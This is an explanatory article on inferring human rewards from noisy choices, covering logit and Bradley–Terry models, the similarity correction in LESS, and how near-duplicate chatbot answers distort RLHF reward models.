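# Inferring what people want from noisy feedback when several behaviours are present at once

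## How a reward is inferred from a choice among several options

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what people want from what they do and approve of. The program learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each behaviour a number for how much a person wants it. A robot or a chatbot can then aim for behaviour with a high number. Researchers use this method because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. A robot told only to reach the kitchen quickly will drive across a clean rug, because its programmer never thought of rugs. Feedback can fill such gaps, but people seldom explain it. Someone who prefers one of two routes is judging the whole route, so the program has to work out whether the travel time, the rug or the distance from a vase made the difference.

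Features are measurable properties of a behaviour, such as travel time, contact with the rug and distance from the vase. In the simplest reward functions, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and learning means finding the weights. A feature is relevant if the person cares about it and irrelevant if they don't, even if it often accompanies what they choose. Any weight the learner puts on an irrelevant feature is called a spurious weight.

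### Feedback as a choice

Almost any reaction to a machine can count as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalised this idea in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treating each piece of feedback as a roughly reward-maximising pick from a choice set, the set of options the person chose from. An option can be a route, a product or a chatbot's answer. It can also be a shove or a button press, which a reward function cannot score directly. The framework therefore uses a grounding function to translate each option into a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through.

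The choice set is easiest to identify in a comparison, because the person is shown two trajectories and picks one. A demonstration leaves the choice set implicit. A person who steers the robot around the rug could have steered it anywhere, so the learner compares the demonstrated trajectory with every other trajectory the person might have shown. When somebody pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding function turns each push into a trajectory by smoothly bending the planned motion to pass through the new position.

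A person who can switch a robot off chooses between having it stand still after its motion so far and letting it carry out the rest of its plan. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do.

Since all these reactions give evidence about the same reward function, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does this at scale for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate probability model for each type of feedback. In its model of stopping, the chance that a person intervenes rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate, rather than coming from the two-option choice.

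### The logit choice model

People do not always pick the best option, so the learner needs a model of how choices scatter around it. The usual one is the logit choice model, which also goes by the names Boltzmann-rational and noisily rational choice. A person with reward function r, facing choice set C, picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / [sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C].

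The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. If one of two routes is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% of the time with β = 3.

One justification for the logit formula adds noise to the reward. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, each annotator's liking for an answer receives a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but slightly lopsided. The annotator picks the answer with the higher total, which yields exactly the logit probabilities. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula differently. They assume only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward. The most random behaviour consistent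 with this assumption also follows the logit model, with a lower β for a less demanding person.

Inference runs the formula backwards. The learner starts with a prior, its degrees of belief in the candidate reward functions before any feedback, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r).

Suppose the learner considers two candidate reward functions equally likely. Under the first, crossing the rug lowers the reward by one unit, and under the second it has no effect on it. A person with β = 1 has a 73% chance of choosing the route around the rug under the first candidate and a 50% chance under the second. Observing that choice once raises the probability of the first candidate from 50% to 59%, and observing it five times raises it to 87%. With many features, this calculation takes too much computation to do exactly, so practical work often uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the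 single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

The formula makes the strong assumption that adding an option never changes the ratio of the choice probabilities of two others. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. When the probability of option a is divided by that of option b, the denominators cancel, leaving exp(β·(r(a) − r(b))), which doesn't depend on any third option. If customers pick tea over coffee two to one, the logit model predicts the same ratio whatever else is on the menu. The assumption fails when some of the options closely resemble one another.

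### Pairs, rankings and chatbots

With only two options the logit model takes a simpler shape, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(a) − r(b)))).

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of several options as a sequence of logit choices. The person picks a favourite from the full set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

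Modern chatbots depend heavily on the two-option form. A reward model is a trained network that scores behaviour in place of a person. For chatbots, it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Developers train it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in its title, RLHF, as three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to human preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

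Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. DPO also has a parameter called β, but here it controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. According to Lambert, RLHF with reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but DPO is still widely used because it is simple.

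Labellers often rank more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so that nine answers gave 36 comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this splitting with fitting the full ranking directly. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that people follow the Plackett–Luce model. Under those assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights, but fitting the full ranking gives estimates that vary less.

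They also constructed cases in which a chatbot that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best possible reward, however much data it has. This happens because the estimates can be far too high for answers that the data hardly cover. A pessimistic version, which lowers the estimated reward of such answers, closes the gap as data accumulate.

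### Why counting features misleads

Counting what people chose can give a wrong idea of what they want, because the counts also depend on which options were available. If 80% of the packets in a shop are red, about 80% of the packets customers take home will be red, even if no customer cares about colour. Someone who looked only at the shopping bags would wrongly conclude that customers prefer red.

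The logit model avoids this mistake, and a line of calculus shows how. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, and ask how the log-probability of an observed choice changes when the learner nudges the weight on one feature. The answer is

β × (feature value of the chosen option − average feature value across the choice set),

where the average weights each option by the probability the model currently gives it. Fitting the model raises a weight when people choose options with more of a feature than the model expects, and lowers it when they choose options with less. In the shop, a model with no weight on colour already expects 80 red packets in every 100 purchases. Customers buy about 80, so the weight stays near zero.

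A choice gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in every option, because the feature's value in the chosen option equals its average across the options, whatever the weights. This keeps the learner from crediting shared features for the choice, but it can also keep the learner from detecting features that people care about. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that contains a rug and a goal. The robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal from a comparison between two routes that both end at the goal. It does learn about the goal from a demonstration, because the implicit choice set includes routes that never get there.

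### Red packets with peanuts

The protection fails when an irrelevant feature varies within the choice set and travels with a relevant one. Suppose shoppers choose between two snacks at a time. In every pair one snack contains peanuts and the other does not, and exactly one of the two comes in a red packet. The peanut snack is the red one in 90% of pairs. Shoppers take the peanut snack 80% of the time and pay no attention to colour. In 100 pairs the choices then come out like this:

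| | Pairs | Shopper takes the peanut snack | Shopper takes the other snack | Red packets taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut snack is red | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 |
| Other snack is red | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 | 74 |

Half the snacks on offer are red, but shoppers choose red 74% of the time. A learner whose only feature is colour has to attribute that surplus to colour. With β set to 1, it gives red a weight of ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. The fit is correct, and this weight gives the best prediction of choices in this shop that colour alone allows.

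Suppose the learner also records peanuts. In the 90 ordinary pairs, the peanut snack is also the red one, and shoppers choose it 80% of the time, so the two weights must add up to ln 4. In the 10 odd pairs, the other snack is red, but shoppers still choose the peanut snack 80% of the time, so the peanut weight minus the colour weight must also be ln 4. Both equations hold only if red has weight 0 and peanuts have weight ln 4, about 1.39. Shoppers still choose more red packets overall, which the model now predicts from the peanut weight alone.

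The colour-only model predicts poorly after a distribution shift, a change between training and use in how features occur together. In a shop where the peanut snack is the red one in only 10% of pairs, the model still predicts that shoppers will take the red packet 74% of the time, but they take it only 26% of the time.

Adding the missing feature is not always enough, because only the 10 odd pairs allow the learner to separate the effect of colour from that of peanuts. Suppose that by chance shoppers took the peanut snack in six of those pairs instead of eight. A result of six or fewer occurs about one time in eight. The fitted weights become about 0.90 for peanuts and 0.49 for red, so two chance purchases give red a sizeable spurious weight. With 100 pairs, the typical error in the colour weight is about 0.42. It would be about 0.25 if a coin toss had decided which snack was red, so the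 90% overlap means that the learner needs nearly three times as many pairs for the same precision. If the peanut snack were red in every pair, more data would not help, because any two weights that add up to ln 4 would fit equally well.

The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove has the same limitation, because it bounds the error in the weights only along directions in which the compared options differed. A learner can therefore predict the choices in its data very well while largely guessing how to divide the weight between two features that vary together.

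### How rational to assume people are

Choices alone cannot determine β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so halving β and doubling every reward leaves them unchanged. β can be interpreted only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, such as a prior or a task whose reward the experimenter already knows. Relative reliability is easier to estimate. The same paper estimates a separate β for each worker jointly with the rewards, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets an annotator's rationality vary with the context.

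Many researchers have set the rationality parameter β to 1 or another convenient constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this matters. They gave simulated people four known reward functions in grid-world navigation tasks, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and picked the β that best explained the feedback. Learning with this fitted β came close to learning with the true one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β worked far better than the default of 1.

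Assuming too high a β hurt much more than assuming too low a β. The logit formula shows why. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is worse by one unit of reward. With an assumed β of 1, the true reward function gives that slip a probability of 27%, so the learner barely lowers the probability it assigns to that function. With an assumed β of 10, the slip has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a single one nearly rules out the true reward function. Too low a β only slows learning, though at β = 0 the learner never moves from its prior.

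Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same asymmetry with a newer method that learns from demonstrations. With few demonstrations, their learner did best with a β below the true value. They also note that most Bayesian methods of this kind still need a designer to set β by hand.

Each person may also need more than one value of β. In a study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparison questions. Fitting β separately for each type of feedback improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

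All of this treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes are often systematic. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and inferred their rewards with a standard logit model at β = 10, which treats those biases as noise. The results were sometimes worse than if the learner had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the logit learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

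Bias can make a reward easier to infer if the learner models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward functions. A far-sighted driver behaved much the same under all four, so the behaviour carried almost no information about the reward (0.004, where full identification is about 1.39). A short-sighted driver behaved differently depending on the reward, and a learner that modelled the short-sightedness gained 0.70. In many of their tests, the learner needed only the type of bias, not its exact strength.

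Ghosal and colleagues judge the plain logit model less harshly. In their simulations, fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness but not from optimism, and the learner often still did much worse than one with a perfect model of the bias. The two papers are compatible. Inference can end up worse than the prior only if the learner draws confident conclusions, and a β of 10 leads to very confident ones. Fitting β lowers that confidence when people behave erratically, but it doesn't identify the direction of their errors.

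When most of the feedback errs in the same direction, a single β is close to useless. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. Three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the sound answer. With fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1, the trained models gave the sound answer less than 2% of the time. It is unsurprising that the values made no difference, since a fixed β mostly stretches or shrinks the learned rewards without changing their order.

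Horter and colleagues then had another language model judge how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspect ones. The share of sound answers rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the model before any of this training. The biased labels were artificial, and the method depends on how well the judge recognises bias. For the four types of bias that the judge could barely recognise, the gain was at most one percentage point.

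### The wrong options or the wrong features

The learner can misinterpret a choice by assuming the wrong set of options, which changes the denominator of the formula, and no value of β corrects this error. For example, including many near-copies of one option distorts the inference, as does including a product the shopper never saw. Jeon and colleagues warn of this error particularly for implicit choice sets, because nobody observes them.

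The learner can also have the wrong features. If its list of features omits peanuts, it attributes the person's choices to the red packets instead. Even if the list includes peanuts, the learner needs enough pairs in which the peanut snack is not the red one to distinguish the effect of peanuts from that of red packets.

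## Similar routes in a robot's model of human choice

A person walking towards a door can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. The two routes are equally good, so the logit model gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more routes on the right, each a few centimetres from the original right-hand route, and all four have the same reward, the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The predicted chance that the person goes left falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the left route hasn't changed.

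Economists call this the duplicates problem. It follows from IIA, which fixes the odds between the left route and each right-hand route at one to one, however many right-hand routes there are. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposed a choice model for robots that avoids the problem. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

### Why trajectories come in clusters

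A designer can delete duplicates from a short menu, but not from a set of trajectories, because trajectories form a continuous space. Shifting any route by a millimetre produces another route with almost the same length and almost the same distance from the obstacle, so every trajectory has many near-copies.

The clusters also differ in size. A wide passage on the right leaves room for more variants than a narrow gap on the left, and the logit model adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the variants on each side. It therefore predicts that people will favour the wider side even when the two sides are equally good. A robot can't add up infinitely many trajectories, so it uses a finite sample. The size of each cluster then depends partly on the program that generated the sample, which has nothing to do with the person.

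### Choosing an attribute first

The remedy comes from economics. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a choice in two steps, which they call the attribute rule. The person first picks an attribute, such as "goes by bus", from those that the available options offer. They then pick one of the options that have it. The probability of choosing option s from choice set A is

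P(s) = sum over attributes x of s: [w(x) / total w of all attributes present in A] × [η(x, s) / total η(x, ·) over the options in A].

Here w(x) is the value of attribute x, and η(x, s) is the intensity with which option s has it. If no two options share an attribute, the second bracket always equals 1 and the rule reduces to the logit model.

Gul and colleagues illustrate the rule with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. Suppose the bus attribute has value 3 and the train attribute has value 2. Against a single bus, the train is chosen 2/5 of the time, or 40%. With all three buses available, the train is still chosen 40% of the time, and each bus 20%. A logit model fitted to the paired choices would cut the train's share to 2/11, about 18%.

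Options can also overlap in part. In another of their examples, airline r flies to two destinations, airline s only to the first and airline t only to the second. A traveller who is indifferent between the destinations and doesn't care about airlines picks r three times in four when choosing between r and either one of the others. With all three available, the traveller picks r half the time, while the logit model would predict three fifths.

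### Dividing by density

LESS applies the attribute rule by treating a trajectory's feature values as its attribute, with a value of exp(β·r). In the simplest case, the trajectories fall into distinct clusters, and all the trajectories in a cluster have identical features. The person picks a cluster by the logit formula, then picks a trajectory at random inside it, so a trajectory in a cluster of n members has a probability proportional to exp(β·r)/n. In the opening example, the left route has a probability of 1/2 and each right-hand route has a probability of 1/6.

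Real trajectories have no clean borders between clusters, so LESS replaces the count n with a soft count:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β·r(ξ)) / [sum of s(ξ, ξ′) over all trajectories ξ′].

In a continuous space the sum becomes an integral. The function s is the similarity kernel, which compares the features of two trajectories. A Gaussian kernel, for example, has the form

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two sets of feature values. It equals 1 for identical features and fades towards 0 as they diverge. The sum measures how densely other trajectories surround ξ. If the three right-hand routes have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and none to the left route, each has a density of 2.8, and the left route gets 48%. If their similarity is only 0.5, the left route gets 40%.

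The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The correction disappears if σ is so small that each sampled trajectory resembles only itself, or so large that all trajectories resemble each other equally. In both cases every trajectory has the same density, and the model reduces to the logit model. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that best describes the spread of the sampled trajectories. This calculation should exclude each trajectory when estimating the density at its own position. Otherwise it will always favour a σ near zero, because each trajectory sits exactly on its own peak. The formula printed in the paper does not make this exclusion, so code that copies it literally may have this problem.

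### What people chose

Bobu and colleagues used a small navigation task to test the two models on people. They recruited 80 participants and excluded three. Participants chose the left route 47.5% of the time in the control trial and 41% of the time in the experimental trial, which added similar routes on the right.

The logit model predicted a 23% share for the left route. It keeps the control trial's odds of 47.5 to 52.5 between the left route and each of the three right-hand routes, which gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525). LESS predicted that the left route's share would stay at 47.5%.

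With 77 people, chance typically moves such a share by five or six percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with LESS and very hard to reconcile with the logit model. The drop from 47.5% to 41% could be due to chance, or participants may have seen some difference between the right-hand routes. If the similarity between those routes were about 0.65, LESS would predict 41%.

### How the error distorts the inferred reward

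A learner that mispredicts choices also draws the wrong conclusions from them. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: the person doesn't care about sides, or the side they chose is worth one extra unit of reward to them. The table shows the probability the learner assigns to a preference after a single choice, with β = 1, one route on the left and a varying number of near-identical routes on the right.

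| Routes on the right | Logit, person went left | Logit, person went right | LESS, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 66% | 54% | 59% |
| 100 | 73% | 50% | 59% |

The logit learner infers too much from a choice in a sparse region and too little from a choice in a crowded one. With 100 routes on the right, it assigns a high probability to the person going right almost regardless of what they want, so observing that choice barely changes its estimate of their preferences.

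Someone with no preference between left and right will go left about half the time. With one route on the left and three on the right, a logit learner predicts a quarter, and it can fit the extra left choices only by giving the left side a spurious weight of ln 3, about 1.10. With 100 routes on the right, the weight is 4.6. More observations increase the learner's confidence in the wrong weight.

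Whether a model should allow for frequency depends on how people divide up their options. Allowing for it was right in the shop full of red packets, where each packet was a separate option for the customer, but it is a mistake when people first choose a side and then a route on that side.

The pattern of over- and under-learning has exceptions. The density of the chosen trajectory doesn't depend on the reward function, so it cancels out when the learner compares two candidate reward functions, and the models differ only in how they add up the alternatives. Suppose there is one shady route on the left, a sunny one in the middle and ten near-identical shady ones on the right, and the person goes left. If the learner started at 50%, the probability that the person values shade by one unit rises to 56% under LESS but only 51% under the logit model, even though the chosen route was in a sparse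 region. A liking for shade would also have made the ten routes on the right more attractive, and the logit model counts every one of them against the hypothesis.

Bobu and colleagues measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true reward. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from simulated people who followed LESS and another 1,200 from people who followed the logit model. Each model gave the true reward a significantly higher probability than the other did when the demonstrations came from simulated people who followed it. Inference was therefore more accurate when the model matched the person. The simulations can't show which model describes real people, so the evidence on that question comes from the navigation study.

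### A robot arm with seven joints

Bobu and colleagues then collected demonstrations from 12 people, who taught a seven-jointed robot arm three tasks. Nobody knew the true reward functions here, so the researchers measured robustness instead. They drew several samples of 10 to 1,000 alternative trajectories and checked how much the inferred reward depended on which sample the robot used.

When the robot learned from single demonstrations, its conclusions varied less under LESS than under the logit model, as the formula suggests. If a sampling program happens to produce nine trajectories on the right for every one on the left, the logit model treats the imbalance as a fact about the person's options, while LESS largely divides it out. But when the robot learned from pooled demonstrations, the logit model was more robust.

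Robustness is also a weaker test than accuracy, because a robot that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior would be perfectly robust. LESS can't compensate for a region that the sample misses altogether, because it only reweights the sampled trajectories.

### Which differences count

LESS uses a list of features to estimate which trajectories people regard as similar. Gul and colleagues explain why no physical measurement can supply such a list. A passenger who cares about colour treats a red bus and a yellow bus as different options, however alike they are mechanically. The relevant attributes depend on the person choosing, so an observer has to infer them from that person's choices.

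Reward learning is circular here, because the learner uses similarity to find out which features are relevant but needs those features to measure similarity. If the feature list omits the distance from a vase, LESS groups a route that brushes the vase with one that keeps clear of it. If the list includes an irrelevant feature, such as the pattern of the floor tiles, LESS may split one cluster into several and bring back part of the logit error. Units also matter, because a feature measured in centimetres contributes far larger differences than one measured in metres unless the designer rescales them.

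The human evidence is also narrow. One small navigation task with an obvious left and right shows that people can treat nearly identical routes as a group, but not how they group the motions of a robot arm, where the boundaries are much harder to see.

### Similar corrections and later models

Transport researchers had faced the same problem on road networks, where many routes share most of their streets. *Path-size logit*, which *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) traces to Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire in 1999, adjusts for this overlap. According to *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018), models in this family add a logarithmic overlap term to a route's reward. LESS has the same form, since dividing exp(β·r) by a density is the same as subtracting the density's logarithm from β·r. The main difference is that LESS measures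 shared features instead of shared road.

The transport literature has the same sampling problem. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that generated sets of routes can bias the inference unless the model accounts for how the analyst produced them. Some models avoid listing routes by treating a journey as a series of choices at junctions, but Tran and colleagues note that independent random disturbances on each road still restrict how travellers in these models can switch between routes.

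Robotics has largely kept the logit model. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) try to compute the model's denominator more accurately for continuous trajectories. Their sampling method, Double Metropolis–Hastings, inferred rewards better than three older approximations in simulations and user studies. But a more accurate denominator brings the learner closer to the logit model, which still gives a larger cluster of similar trajectories more probability. One of the older approximations happens to avoid this because it replaces the denominator with the exponentiated reward of the single best trajectory, which near-copies don't change. However, it is accurate only for people who almost always choose the best option.

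Other work changes the model of the person. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) applies the logit idea to policies (rules for acting in every situation) instead of single trajectories. It addresses systematic mistakes more than near-copies. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) is closer to the attribute rule because its simulated demonstrator makes two logit choices, first of a plan and then of a way to carry it out.

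*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) recommends the *nested logit* model for similar options. This model sorts options into groups and treats the decision as a logit choice between groups, followed by another within the chosen group. If a group holds n equally good options, its weight grows as n to the power μ/β, where β governs choices within the group and μ governs choices between groups. When β and μ are equal, every option counts in full, as in the plain logit model. As β rises relative to μ, each extra option adds less weight. A designer has to define the groups in advance, which LESS avoids by using graded similarity.

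In work on language models, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) also gives less weight to similar options, which in this case are near-duplicate text answers.

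## Four chatbot answers at once, three of them alike

Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and a chatbot offers two guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog" and "cat". People choose each guess half the time. Then the chatbot adds a third guess, "feline". Dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A logit model with equal rewards for all three words predicts 1/3 each, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

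*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why the assumption suits text badly. Almost any answer has rewordings that people like equally well. The near-identical routes in the robot study caused the same problem. A chatbot developer can run into it just by showing annotators four answers instead of two.

The model divides people into two types and answers into two kinds. Each person gets a reward of 1 from answers of the kind they like and 0 from the other kind, and picks at random among the answers they like. As long as a list contains both kinds, adding answers of one kind doesn't change the share of people who choose that kind.

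### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They report results for one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and say that other questions gave similar results. The answers came from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to just say no, while GPT-4 tended to add information, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project.

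GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, it was told to look for either an informative answer (70% probability) or a concise one (30%). It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the query contained two answers or four.

The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers in the second. They trained a reward model on each set and tested both on 1,000 pairs of new answers, where the two answers in each pair responded to the same question.

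The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher and predicted about 70% of the test choices, which is roughly the best possible when annotators split 70 to 30. The one trained on lists of four tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher, and its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than chance.

The instructions nearly guaranteed that the simulated annotators would be indifferent between three informative answers. The experiment therefore shows what standard reward learning does with such choices, but it provides little evidence about how often real annotators make them.

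### Why the ranking reverses

Let p be the share of people who want an informative answer. If they split evenly over three such answers, each gets a share of p/3, and the single concise answer gets 1 − p. The logit model matches these shares only if

r(informative) − r(concise) = ln( p / (3(1 − p)) ).

This gap is negative whenever p is below 3/4. With p = 0.7, each informative answer gets 23% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.9), about −0.25. Pairwise comparisons would have given a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about +0.85. The two gaps differ by ln 3, the same spurious weight that the single route on the left gained from having three routes on the right. For a new pair, the reward model trained on lists predicts that 44% of people will prefer the informative answer, but 70% do.

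Here the logit model underestimates how much people like the frequent kind of answer, because it corrects for three separate options when people see the three similar answers as one. In the shop full of red packets, by contrast, plain counting overestimated how much people liked red.

The reversal at p = 0.7 happens only if people are almost entirely indifferent between the three similar answers. If the extra answers raised the total share choosing an informative answer from 70% to 75%, the fitted gap would be zero. If people obeyed IIA, that share would be 87.5% and the fit would be correct. At any share below 87.5%, the fit still undervalues informative answers, even when it ranks them correctly.

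AI systems that choose from lists may fall in between. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Each added option shifted the odds between two existing ones by more than noise could explain, and new options partly replaced similar ones.

In practice a chatbot generates the lists, so the mix varies. Xu and colleagues work out when the ranking reverses if a chatbot produces the majority's kind of answer with probability ζ and each list has k answers. The reward comes out backwards if p is smaller than

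F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ),

which is the average share of the majority's kind in lists that contain both kinds. For pairs, F is always 1/2, so the majority wins. For lists of four from a chatbot that produces the majority's kind 80% of the time, F is 0.66, and as lists grow longer it approaches 0.8. A chatbot that already favours popular answers therefore makes it harder for those answers to earn a high reward. In simulations where 60% of people wanted the common kind, training on larger lists produced chatbots that almost always gave the other kind. DPO fails under the same condition as training with a reward model, because both have the same optimum.

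### Top choices, pairs and rankings

Ordinary pairwise training mostly avoids this problem. If both answers in a pair are of the same kind, the choice between them is random and gives no information about how much people prefer one kind to the other. If they are of different kinds, there is no third answer to take choices away from either of them.

Xu and colleagues suggest turning a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what the annotator reports. The table shows five treatments of the running example, where p = 0.7 and each list has one concise and three informative answers.

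| Feedback and how the learner uses it | Fitted gap in favour of informative answers |
|---|---|
| One answer of each kind, Bradley–Terry | 0.85 |
| Favourite of four, logit | −0.25 |
| Favourite of four, recorded as beating each of the other three | −0.25 |
| Full ranking of four, split into all its pairs | 0.85 |
| Full ranking of four, Plackett–Luce | 1.37 |

Splitting a choice of favourite into pairwise comparisons does not remove the bias towards the concise answer. A person who picks the concise answer gives it three wins over informative ones, while a person who picks an informative answer gives it only one win over the concise one. The other two wins are over near-copies and carry no information about the gap between informative and concise answers. A full ranking removes the imbalance, because somebody who wants information places all three informative answers above the concise one.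 InstructGPT's training used full rankings split into pairs, so it would have avoided this bias.

The Plackett–Luce model overcorrects because it counts a ranking with the concise answer last as three separate losses for that answer, but a ranking with it first as only one win. The advantage that Zhu and colleagues found for fitting whole rankings may not carry over here, because people who see three of the answers as interchangeable do not follow the Plackett–Luce model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Plackett–Luce as the standard model for ranked lists.

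### When the number of possible wordings matters

Two other training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a chatbot's answers reflect the spread of opinion, so if 60% of people prefer one idea, the chatbot should express it 60% of the time. It uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward, with no separate reward model.

Suppose the majority's idea has 10 possible wordings and the minority's has m, with the wordings of each idea equally likely. When people choose between one wording of each idea, they split 60 to 40, so training makes each majority wording 1.5 times as probable as each minority wording. The total probability of the majority's idea is then 15/(15 + m). With m = 10 this is 60%, as intended. With m = 100 it drops to 13%, even though people's preferences are the same.

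Sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, pushes the probability of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one by a set margin. It too fixes a ratio between individual wordings, so the majority's idea loses probability as the minority's idea is worded in more ways. Having many wordings therefore helps an idea under SLiC, whereas it hurt in the lists of four. DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it measures each answer's probability relative to the original model, which already spreads an idea's probability over its wordings.

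Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten. They did not test this prediction on real chatbots.

### Copies that change a pairwise result

In the two-type model, near-copies don't change the outcome of pairwise training because there are only two kinds of answer. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-copies can change it when there are three kinds and people disagree.

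The standard method is known to rank answers by their average win rate if the reward model can score each answer freely and the data cover all pairs equally. An answer's average win rate is the share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn one. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Adding copies of one answer changes which answers the others are compared with.

Their example has three answers, a, b and c, and three groups of people. The first group (40%) prefers a, then b, then c. The second (30%) prefers c, then a, then b, and the third (30%) prefers b, then c, then a. Within each group, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers then add an exact copy of c.

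| Answer | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Average win rate | Average with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Answer b does well against c and answer a does not, so adding a copy of c moves b into first place, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the copy still comes last. The effect depends on disagreement between groups. If everyone had the same reward function and chose by the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates would fit a single set of rewards, and copies would make almost no difference.

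### Exact and approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a list of numbers that captures its important features, such as an embedding that a language model produces from the text. Two answers are exact clones if their lists are identical, which implies that every person values them equally. A method has exact independence of clones if adding an exact clone leaves all the learned rewards unchanged.

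Standard reward learning fails even this weak test, as the example with a second c shows. A developer can easily fix this by merging identical answers before training, but that helps little with chatbots, which seldom produce the same text twice. Two answers that are identical except for one synonym would still count as different.

The researchers therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. For any positive tolerance δ, there must be a positive distance ε such that, when an answer is added within ε of an existing one, the two receive rewards within δ of each other and no existing reward changes by more than δ. The requirement applies only when the data reflect the true win rates, because extra comparisons are informative when data are scarce. Exact clones are at distance zero, so a method that fails the exact test also fails this one.

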